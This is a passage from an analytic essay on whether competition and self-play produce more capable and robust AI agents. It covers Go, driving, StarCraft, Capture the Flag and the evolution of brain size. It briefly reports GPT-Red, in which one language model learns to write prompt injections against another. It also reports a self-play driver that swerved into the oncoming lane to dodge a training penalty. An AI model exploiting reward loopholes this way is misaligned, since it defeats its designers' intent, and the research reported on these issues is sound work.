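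Neither comparison can show that competition caused the gains. The randomly initialised network had no previous experience, so beating it shows only that very long practice helped slightly. The curiosity-trained network had experience but no tasks, so the gains over it could come from having a task rather than from competing. Curiosity training also required the researchers to choose what information defined a situation, which hide-and-seek didn't. Agents moved the boxes most when the researchers used only the boxes' positions, and much less when they used everything the agent could observe. This supports the paper's argument that competition needs less human guidance than curiosity does in complex environments.

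Baker and colleagues did not compare their agents with one that had practised alone, for as many games, on many different tasks with the same boxes, ramps and random rooms. Such an agent could have learned to fetch objects, block doorways, climb over walls and remember routes. DeepMind later investigated the effect of varied tasks on a much larger scale with XLand.

### Self-play driving

Driving is a more practical test, because researchers can put a trained model on roads and in traffic it has never encountered. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Apple, using a simulator called Gigaflow. A single network controlled up to 150 road users in each simulated world, from pedestrians to lorries, and learned from all their experience. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, equivalent to about 9,500 years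 of continuous driving, and used no recordings of human drivers.

The researchers then tested the network without further training on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, three simulators with their own traffic and definitions of good driving. It beat the previous best system on each one, even though people had designed or trained each of those systems specifically for its benchmark. In Waymax, the network had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five of them.

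This transfer is much stronger than in hide-and-seek, although the task was still driving. The nuPlan and Waymax maps were new to the network, but its eight training maps came from CARLA, randomly stretched and reflected. In both nuPlan and Waymax, simple programs controlled the other cars, starting from recorded human traffic, although the paper's abstract says the real-world scenarios took place "amidst human drivers".

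The paper's most quoted safety figure, an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from yet another setting, in which the network drove among copies of itself and the researchers had set every copy to prioritise safety. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the human average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States.

Gigaflow also may not count as competitive training. Each simulated driver earned rewards for reaching its own destinations, staying in lane and making progress, and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and driving uncomfortably. No driver earned anything for making another one fail, and a crash could cost both drivers points. Drivers did compete for space when they merged or crossed a junction, but they usually all benefited if traffic kept moving. *Building reliable sim driving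 agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play have come in variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum, meaning that one driver's gain need not be another's loss. Gigaflow is therefore evidence for the value of training among other learners, but only weak evidence for the value of competition.

Other learners were only one source of variety in Gigaflow. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents another driving simulator, describes Gigaflow as a combination of self-play and domain randomization, which varies the simulated world so that the learner can't rely on its details. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomized the size and handling of vehicles, the timing of traffic lights and how much weight each driver gave each reward. They also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

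Driving skills learned against opponents can fail to carry over to a car that handles differently. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu trained drivers by self-play on a map of their own city and then tested them in the CARLA simulator. Their early models made no meaningful progress there because CARLA's cars respond differently to steering and acceleration. The models became usable only after the researchers randomly varied the strength of both controls during training.

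Even then, their model that completed more of its routes scored between 17 and 29 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. This doesn't refute the Apple result, since the Tartu networks were about ten times smaller and were trained on far less driving, none of it on CARLA's maps. Training among other drivers had taught the model to avoid crashes, and it collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. But it often broke traffic rules, which the other drivers had given it little reason to obey on an empty road. At stop signs, it generally stopped only if another vehicle was approaching, because the training reward had no penalty for driving through. In about 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers reviewed, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which had avoided the penalty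 in training.

### Driving with and without other learners

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, came much closer to the missing comparison. Xiaomi's engineers trained one driving model by reinforcement learning among cars that followed recordings or simple rules. They trained another in the same simulator with the same objective, but let the model being trained also control up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. They then ran both models through six closed-loop tests in nuPlan, in which the driver's actions affect what happens next.

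The single learner averaged 93.01 out of 100, and the best self-play version averaged 93.11. Three other self-play versions, which trained with extra disturbances, data augmentation or both, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. Xiaomi's engineers therefore conclude that self-play had no consistent advantage.

The comparison wasn't exact, because the self-play drivers trained in a quarter as many parallel worlds, for twice as many updates, and on slightly fewer recorded scenes. The engineers also attribute the result partly to the test. In nuPlan, the other cars follow either recordings or a simple formula, so a driver gets little credit for handling the interactions that occur in real traffic. They chose self-play for the version they put on a small fleet of real cars because they expected responsive traffic to provide more natural practice. That is reasonable, but their demonstration on a crowded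 city road didn't include the single-learner version for comparison.

Driving skills learned through self-play could fail to carry over to traffic with human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025), which presents a method for keeping self-play drivers closer to human behaviour, notes that drivers trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. For example, identical drivers could settle on a convention for who goes first at a narrow gap that works in training but fails when a human driver expects something else.

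The Xiaomi result still weakens the case for the strong claim about competition. The two drivers practised the same task with the same kind of reward, and adding other learners improved the average by a tenth of a point at best. At least on this benchmark, most of the skill seems to have come from trial and error in a large and varied set of driving scenes.

### Robot soccer

The most ambitious recent claim comes from the robotics company Skild AI. In *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026), it reports training a humanoid in simulation to play soccer against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. At first the simulated player could barely walk, but it later learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years, the company transferred the policy to a physical robot and had it play a match.

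Transferring a skill from simulation to hardware is an achievement, because a physical robot's motors, weight and footing never quite match the simulated ones. But the robot played the same game in both. Skild AI reports no match scores and no comparison with a robot trained another way, such as by practising dribbling and shooting alone. The company calls the result "a bright green flag for self-play on the road to physical AGI" and says it is extending the approach, which it describes as general, to everyday tasks. A useful test would be whether the soccer robot learns to carry boxes or climb stairs faster than one that spent the same 140 simulated years on varied solo exercises.

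## Do self-play champions hold up against unfamiliar opponents, and do populations help?

An agent trained by self-play practises only in the situations that it and its copies produce. If no copy tries a certain odd strategy, the agent gets no practice against it, even over millions of games. The best player in an isolated chess club could have the same problem when a visitor plays an opening that nobody there has seen.

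Researchers look for such gaps by freezing a trained agent, the victim, and training a new agent, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary's results give a minimum estimate of the victim's exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly for a game as large as Go.

### Simulated runners and wrestlers

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries to attack the simulated athletes that Bansal and colleagues had trained. Each athlete had learned from at least 680 million steps of self-play against old versions of its opponent. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

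The clearest result came from the game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner fell because of what it observed. When the researchers hid the adversary's movements by always reporting a typical starting position, the runner won 99% of games. Hiding the ordinary blocker's movements in the same way raised that blocker's win rate to 78%. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner. The adversary had found particular postures that made this runner's network fail.

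The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents won. Four-legged wrestlers were even harder to attack. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an adversary with fewer joints controls less of what its victim observes.

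Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved runner, then won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Beating KataGo

The simulated athletes were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns and chooses its moves much as AlphaZero does.

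Their first adversary used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins were close to a technicality, and the researchers stopped them completely by adding a simple rule about when KataGo could pass. They then trained a second adversary.

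The second attack exploits a real misjudgement by KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
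|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence, because searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, much more than the first attack used.

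Both adversaries are bad at Go and lose to human amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top theory of Czarnecki and colleagues, which predicts that such cycles become rarer as skill increases. The adversaries' weakness may also explain why self-play didn't find the attack, since self-play gives a learner little incentive to explore a strategy that loses to almost everyone.

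People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo and four other Go programs. Most of the players Wang and colleagues describe are experts, though, and someone who would lose to these programs in normal play would still need enough skill to steer the game towards a ring.

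### Three attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suspected that such networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch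 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

They then trained new adversaries against all three.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
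| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The two attacks at 512 positions per move took about 6% and less than 5% as much computation as training their victims. Four of the five attacks were versions of the same ring. Human players find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably transfer to the next, even though the game was the same.

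The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. After the nine rounds, it beat all the earlier adversaries. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and more training didn't improve the attack. Enough rounds might eventually remove the remaining weaknesses, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. One of the newer attacks is also difficult for people to learn and requires more precision the more KataGo searches, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so current versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

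Because the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works only against that opponent. They also say the weakness may come from deep learning in general. A decisive test would need an equally strong Go program trained without self-play.

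Training against learned attackers can still be worthwhile. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one language model learns to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a second model reads, and the second model learns to resist them. The defender's resistance rose fairly steadily on tests not used in training. But the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, the same lack of variety that made KataGo vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two ways to get more variety. MADRID searches for game situations in which an agent blunders, without training an adversary, and MAESTRO varies the opponent and the environment together.

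### Two meanings of "population"

Researchers often propose population-based training as a remedy, but the term covers two different techniques.

Population based training, in its original form, tunes the settings of the learning algorithm, such as how much the network changes after each batch of experience. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to single-player Atari games and to networks that generate images. Neither the tuning nor these tasks give an agent experience of unfamiliar opponents. In Atari, 20 to 40 learners were enough for consistent gains. The benefit came largely from changing the settings during training, and training a new network with the best final settings from the start did not reproduce it.

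The second technique keeps a variety of opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested it without evolving any settings. They trained a main agent against a group of opponents that differed only in their random starting networks, then trained new adversaries against the main agent. In Laser Tag, one of their two games, players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outplay an agent that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Agents that had trained against 20 to 80 opponents took longer to exploit, and larger groups generally helped more, although the results were noisy. In the other game, a simple contest over position, training against two opponents worked as well as training against any larger number.

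This supports the idea that varied opponents make an agent more robust, but training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play for the same number of steps. The self-play agents didn't get that extra computation, so the experiment can't show that a population is the best way to use it. The new adversaries also eventually succeeded in Laser Tag, so the population delayed exploitation there but didn't prevent it.

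### Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents combined both techniques. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) describes a version of the game in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player can tag an opponent to send it home. Each five-minute game takes place on a new, randomly generated map.

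Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games each. For every game, the software picked one agent at random and then chose three others, favouring those that the first would beat about half the time. The p(1 − p) argument supports this kind of even matching, but here the players were different agents instead of copies of one agent. Weak agents also periodically copied the networks and settings of stronger ones.

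The settings included each agent's own rewards. A win or loss after five minutes gives an agent very little information about which of its thousands of actions helped, so the agents also earned points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Training across the population gradually adjusted how many points each event was worth, keeping values that led to more wins.

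Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions. Agents trained by self-play learned nothing when they were rewarded only for winning. With the game's standard points as the reward, they did learn, but levelled off below strong human players. The full system's agents played much better than strong humans, and on unfamiliar maps a pair of them captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

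Varied opponents can't be credited with that whole gap. In one intermediate version, which kept the standard points, replacing self-play with a population changed the opponents, the teammates and the tuning of settings at once. Later versions added the evolved rewards and a network with a fast and a slow memory. A cleaner experiment would keep the thirty agents but freeze their settings, or evolve the settings of agents that play only against themselves.

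The agents also tagged more accurately than humans (80% compared with 48%) and responded faster to a newly visible opponent (258 milliseconds compared with 559). They still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level.

Agents trained in a population still had weaknesses that people could exploit. Two professional games testers practised together against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map that the agents had never trained on, and after six hours they could win consistently. They mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their movements to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time and drew another 6.3%. So changing the map protected the agents partly by preventing the testers from studying a habit for long enough to exploit it.

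### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II was a natural test for league training because no single plan beats all the others. Players choose one of three races, gather resources, and build armies that their opponents can only partly see until the armies meet. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained twelve learners at once and regularly added frozen copies of them to a common pool. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

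| Role | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | Each other, all past players, and past exploiters that still cause trouble | To become the final players |
| Main exploiters | 3, one per race | The main agents | To find weaknesses in the current main agents |
| League exploiters | 6, two per race | All past players | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

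A main agent played about half its games against past players, with the hardest ones chosen most often. If x is the agent's chance of beating a certain player, that player is chosen with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p controls how strongly the selection favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, for example, a player that the agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. Players that it always beats are never chosen, so it doesn't waste games on them as it would in fictitious play.

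The main exploiters don't have to be good all-round players. Once one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting network to look for a weakness again. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* gives an example of what main agents learned from this. In a sample match, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a planned gap in a defensive wall. Oriol Vinyals attributed the habit to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters.

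Vinyals and colleagues measured the league's contribution in a smaller set-up with one map and one race. They first compared different compositions.

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance (higher means less exploitable) |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points means winning about 84% of games against the version without exploiters. Exploitability also differed by a large amount. A second comparison had no exploiters and varied only how the main agents chose their opponents.

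| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version (averaged over training) |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, the hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| The latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half the latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was nearly as strong as the best mixture of opponents, with a gap of 21 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. But agents trained with plain self-play were much more likely to forget how to beat an earlier version. Adding old opponents therefore raised average strength very little but greatly reduced forgetting, while adding opponents trained to find weaknesses improved both strength and robustness.

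These gains required using much of the computation to produce opponents. Nine of the twelve learners in the full league were exploiters, and each learner used the same amount of hardware, so exploiters accounted for three quarters of the training computation. If the smaller experiments gave each learner the same number of steps, as their description suggests, the leagues with exploiters also used more computation in total.

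In this game, human data made a much bigger difference than the league. Every learner started by imitating games from a collection of 971,000 human recordings, and training continued to penalise it for straying too far from human play. In the smaller set-up, self-play without any human data reached a rating of 149, while imitation alone reached 936. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse when it first tries air units, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct decisions needed to use them well.

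### Matches against the public

AlphaStar then played anonymously on StarCraft II's official online ladder. The version that had only imitated humans ranked above 84% of players, and the final version ranked above 99.8%. The ladder paired the final version with opponents near its own level, and it won 61 of its last 90 matches.

OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 by self-play, beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, according to Vinyals and colleagues. The game had simplified rules and a restricted choice of characters, and some of the agents' behaviour was hard-coded.

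Results like these are good evidence of average strength, but an opponent is unlikely to find a rare weakness in a few games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its blind spot before they trained a program to look for weaknesses. The AlphaStar paper acknowledges that its anonymous matches did not directly measure how exploitable the agent would be under repeated play. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues may be more robust than self-play. Researchers could test this by freezing AlphaStar's final network and training a new adversary against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

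### Unfamiliar teammates

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. There is no such guarantee with new partners in a cooperative game, because partners can settle on a convention that fails with everyone else. For example, identical drivers might learn a way to pass through a narrow gap that doesn't work with other drivers.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well trained agents work with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play worked well with copies of themselves but poorly with people. Agents from population-based training had the same weakness, while agents that practised with a model of human play did better.

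Training with a more varied population can recover much of the performance lost with unfamiliar partners, without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained several agents separately, so that each could develop its own conventions, and saved early versions of each to serve as unskilled partners. A new agent then learned to play Overcooked with all of them. It scored higher with human partners than self-play agents did, and people preferred working with it. The difference between the two Overcooked results suggests that the number of agents in a population matters less than how differently they behave.

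The Capture the Flag agents also played alongside people they had not trained with. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their chance of winning was only about 5%. This may be a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, as Jaderberg and colleagues believe, but a very strong agent could also improve a team's chances while mostly ignoring its teammate.

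### Robustness without breadth

All these methods widen the range of players an agent can handle in one game. Results from population training therefore support the claim that varied opponents produce more robust systems, but showing that they also produce more general ability would require testing the agents on a different task.

Jaderberg and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They removed the opponents from Capture the Flag and had two copies of an agent cooperate to collect flags on unfamiliar maps, a task they call "fetch".

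| Agent | Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with standard points | Capture the Flag | 9 |
| Population with standard points | Capture the Flag | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | Capture the Flag | 23 |
| Full system, with two-speed memory | Capture the Flag | 37 |
| Population with evolved rewards | Fetch only | 30 |
| Full system, with two-speed memory | Fetch only | 44 |

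The game's built-in scripted players, which don't learn, also scored 14. Replacing self-play with a population raised the score by five flags, and some of that may have come from better settings. Evolved rewards added nine more, and the change in the network added 14. So most of the improvement came from parts of the system unrelated to the variety of opponents.

The last two rows are closer to the missing baseline. Agents that had practised fetch, with a teammate but no opponents, collected seven more flags than the same kind of agent trained on the full competitive game. The comparison is partly unfair to the competitive agents, who did well without training for fetch, while the fetch agents had practised the test itself. But fetch is just Capture the Flag without opponents. A fairer test of breadth would use tasks that neither group had practised.

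## What do evolutionary arms races show?

Adapting organisms have competed with each other for billions of years, and evolution has produced general intelligence in humans. Some researchers believe that rivalry among our ancestors was responsible. Richard Ngo draws on the same history to argue that multi-agent training could be dangerous.

Biologists call this kind of escalation an arms race. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), explain that an adaptation in one lineage can change the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If each side keeps responding to the other, runaway escalation may follow. The two sides can belong to different species, like cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use, or to the same species, as in the argument about human intelligence.

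Species in an arms race don't necessarily get better at surviving. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen noticed that old groups of organisms in the fossil record seemed about as likely to go extinct as young ones. If species became steadily better adapted, the old groups should have been safer. He proposed that each species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too, so it has to keep changing just to survive as well as it did before. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

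### The case for rivalry

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave the classic version of the argument in *The social function of intellect* (1976). He noted that apes reason impressively in laboratories but seem to have little use for reasoning in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months mostly ate, slept and played. Chimpanzees do use sticks to fish for termites, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying others, which takes much less intelligence than inventing it. Evolution rarely maintains an ability that uses a lot of resources but has no benefit, so the apes must be using their intelligence for something else.

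Humphrey argues that social life drove the evolution of intelligence. Each member of a group benefits from keeping the group together and also from outmanoeuvring the others. As in chess, an animal has to consider several possible replies to each move, and its opponent is thinking too. The rivals also belong to the same breeding population, so any inherited trait that helps an individual outwit its fellows will spread, and later generations will face cleverer opponents. Humphrey calls this a "ratchet". It stops when intelligence becomes a burden, for example because social disputes take up too much time.

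Humphrey's ratchet is essentially an autocurriculum, but it starts only once a society is already complex. In his account, societies become complex because the young need years of protection and teaching. He also proposes that the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together, so his theory depends on cooperation as much as on rivalry.

Later work emphasised one side or the other. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* focused on manipulation and alliances, and Byrne and Nadia Corp later reported that primates with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, deceive each other more often. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar focused on the number of relationships an animal has to manage. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, he found that primates with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups, but found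 no such relationship between neocortex size and the ecological variables he tested. He suggested that the number of neurons limits how many relationships an individual can keep track of. Dunbar (1998) contrasted this "social brain hypothesis" with the conventional view that brains evolved to solve ecological problems.

Dunbar's result is weaker evidence for the argument from rivalry than it seems, although it's often used to support that argument. An animal might keep track of fifty relationships to exploit the other members of its group, or to share food and avoid fights.

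### Groups, fruit and leaves

The correlation with group size has also not held up well in larger samples. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used many more primates and a more recent family tree. After they accounted for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size and several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

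Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, object that the usual statistical method assumes that brains adapt instantly when a species changes its way of life. They instead estimated the speed of adaptation, using data on 128 species. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. More complex social systems generally went with larger brains, but group size itself had a slightly negative effect, contrary to what Dunbar's original finding would suggest. They explain the leaf-eaters' smaller brains mostly by digestion rather than intelligence, because leaves require a large gut, which may leave less energy for the brain.

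Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality and cooperative behaviour correlated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body. The social and dietary explanations may also be compatible. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) links larger brains to living in large groups as a defence against predators, but finds that substantial brain growth was possible only in species that ate more fruit. On this account, the pressure for larger brains came from predators, and group living was a cooperative response.

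Octopuses and their relatives show that large brains can evolve without much social life. Most are solitary and short-lived, and many are cannibals. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species and found larger brains in those living in shallow water and on the seafloor, where there are more calories and more complicated surroundings. They found no link between brain size and measures of sociality. They don't claim that habitat caused the difference, and they cite a recent meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition across many studies, mostly of mammals and birds.

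None of these comparisons can easily show whether living in bigger groups caused large brains or resulted from them, since a species that became clever for some other reason might then be able to live in bigger groups. They also rarely separate the effects of competition from those of cooperation.

### A model that separates them

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to try to solve both problems. Simulated females use skills to get energy, and they need brain tissue to learn and remember those skills. Energy spent on growing the brain isn't available for the rest of the body or for reproduction, and how females divide their energy among the three evolves. They face four kinds of challenge: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, competing against another individual, and teaming up with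 a partner to compete against another pair.

Her chance of success at a challenge is

c / (c + d)

where c is her competence, which rises with skill, and d is the difficulty. When she is up against nature, d is a fixed number. When she is up against a rival, d is the rival's competence. The table applies this formula with the values from a later version of the model, leaving out the food that mothers give their young. The model measures skill as an amount of stored information.

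| Skill of everyone in the population | Chance of success alone against nature | Chance of success against an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 terabytes | 47% | 50% |
| 2 terabytes | 74% | 50% |
| 4 terabytes | 91% | 50% |

In the model, a female with 4 terabytes of skill in a population where the others have 2 would beat her rivals 77% of the time, so selection can favour bigger brains. Once the others catch up, each female again wins half her contests, but her brain now needs more energy. This is a small-scale example of the Red Queen hypothesis. In some versions of the model, arms races began, but brain size then cycled or collapsed because energy became so hard to obtain that selection favoured females who stopped growing and reproduced early.

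González-Forero and Gardner used a model to search for the mixture of challenges that would produce the brain and body size of a modern woman. The best fit was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperation, 10% competition between groups and close to 0% competition between individuals. These percentages describe the challenges individuals face, not how much each one contributed to brain growth. In the model's reconstruction of human evolution, ecological challenges increase brain size and social ones decrease it. Cooperation decreases it because partners can rely on each other's skills.

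In González-Forero and Gardner's model, ecology alone wasn't enough to produce a fully human brain and body. Learning also had to remain useful as skill increased. They suggest this could happen if young people learn from a culture's accumulated knowledge, although the model does not represent culture directly. Leibo and colleagues also thought that our long cultural memory was what set humans apart.

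The model does explain some things that correlations can't. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the work, McElreath (2018) points out that human children grow their brains at the expense of their bodies more than other apes do, which leaves them small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. The model reproduces this long childhood as well as adult size.

But several of the model's assumptions favour ecology. González-Forero and Gardner set some uncertain values, such as the energy that learning takes, to match human growth in a version with only ecological challenges, and then kept those values when they added social ones. In the model, females of the same age compete for energy. It leaves out mates, alliances and deception, which are also part of Humphrey's ratchet. The difficulty of an ecological challenge also never changes, whereas real prey evolve better ways to escape.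 Some of the challenges classed as ecological may therefore be part of an arms race with other species.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a later version of the model that simulates the path of evolution as well as its endpoint. In this version, selection directly favours only the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. The human brain evolves to be large as a by-product, because under the right ecological and cultural conditions, mutations that increase brain size also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life.

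That result follows partly from the model's assumptions that everyone has the same chance of surviving, however clever they are, and that fertility depends directly only on follicles. Selection in the model therefore cannot directly favour intelligence. An earlier study had concluded that selection must have acted on brain size itself.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) then compared the simulated paths with fossils. The path to *Homo sapiens* matched fairly well. The simulated Neanderthals reached their typical brain size too early, and the simulated brains of *Homo habilis* swung between 400 grams and almost 1,000 before stabilizing. The researchers call their answer relatively uncertain because they have only one model so far and haven't systematically tested it against alternatives. The work still weakens the claim that human brains required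 an arms race, because it shows how they could have grown without one, but it can't rule out that an arms race contributed.

### Shells, venom and speed

Even if rivalry did contribute to human intelligence, generalising from it is a bigger problem, because almost every species competes with something, including species such as oysters that did not become intelligent. The fact that our ancestors competed is therefore weak evidence that competition made them intelligent.

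Most evolutionary arms races have produced adaptations much narrower than general intelligence. Frozen Evolution's *Coevolution often resembles an arms race* gives the example of a snail that evolves a stronger shell while the fish that eat it evolve stronger jaw muscles or sharper jaws. Snakes that eat poisonous newts have evolved resistance to the newts' toxin. In each case, selection favoured a trait that worked against the current opponent and took few resources, as a thicker shell usually does compared with a larger brain.

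Arms races can also be lopsided, because the side facing stronger selection may out-evolve the other. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, since a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Self-play in a zero-sum game avoids this problem because the designers make the stakes equal.

A defender of the argument could reasonably restrict it to arms races in which members of the same species compete by thinking. But rivalry within a species has also produced antlers and peacocks' tails, and many monkeys have complicated social lives without having developed anything like human intelligence. So if social rivalry was necessary, it was probably not sufficient, and other conditions such as a rich diet, long childhoods and culture would have to explain why humans were different. We can't test this properly with a single case, because any species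 that asks how it became so intelligent will find competition in its past, whether or not competition was the reason.

### Evolving programs and creatures

Computer simulations can run evolution with and without an opponent, as the computer scientist Danny Hillis did in 1990 with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a sequence and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The network has to sort every possible sequence, and the fewer comparators it uses, the better. The best network known at the time for 16 numbers, from 1969, used 60 comparators.

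Hillis first evolved networks without an evolving opponent. He then added a second population, made up of small sets of test sequences, which he called parasites. A network scored well if it sorted its tests, and a set of tests scored well if the network failed.

| Method | Comparators in the best 16-number network |
|---|---|
| Evolution without coevolving tests | 65 |
| Evolution with coevolving tests | 61 |
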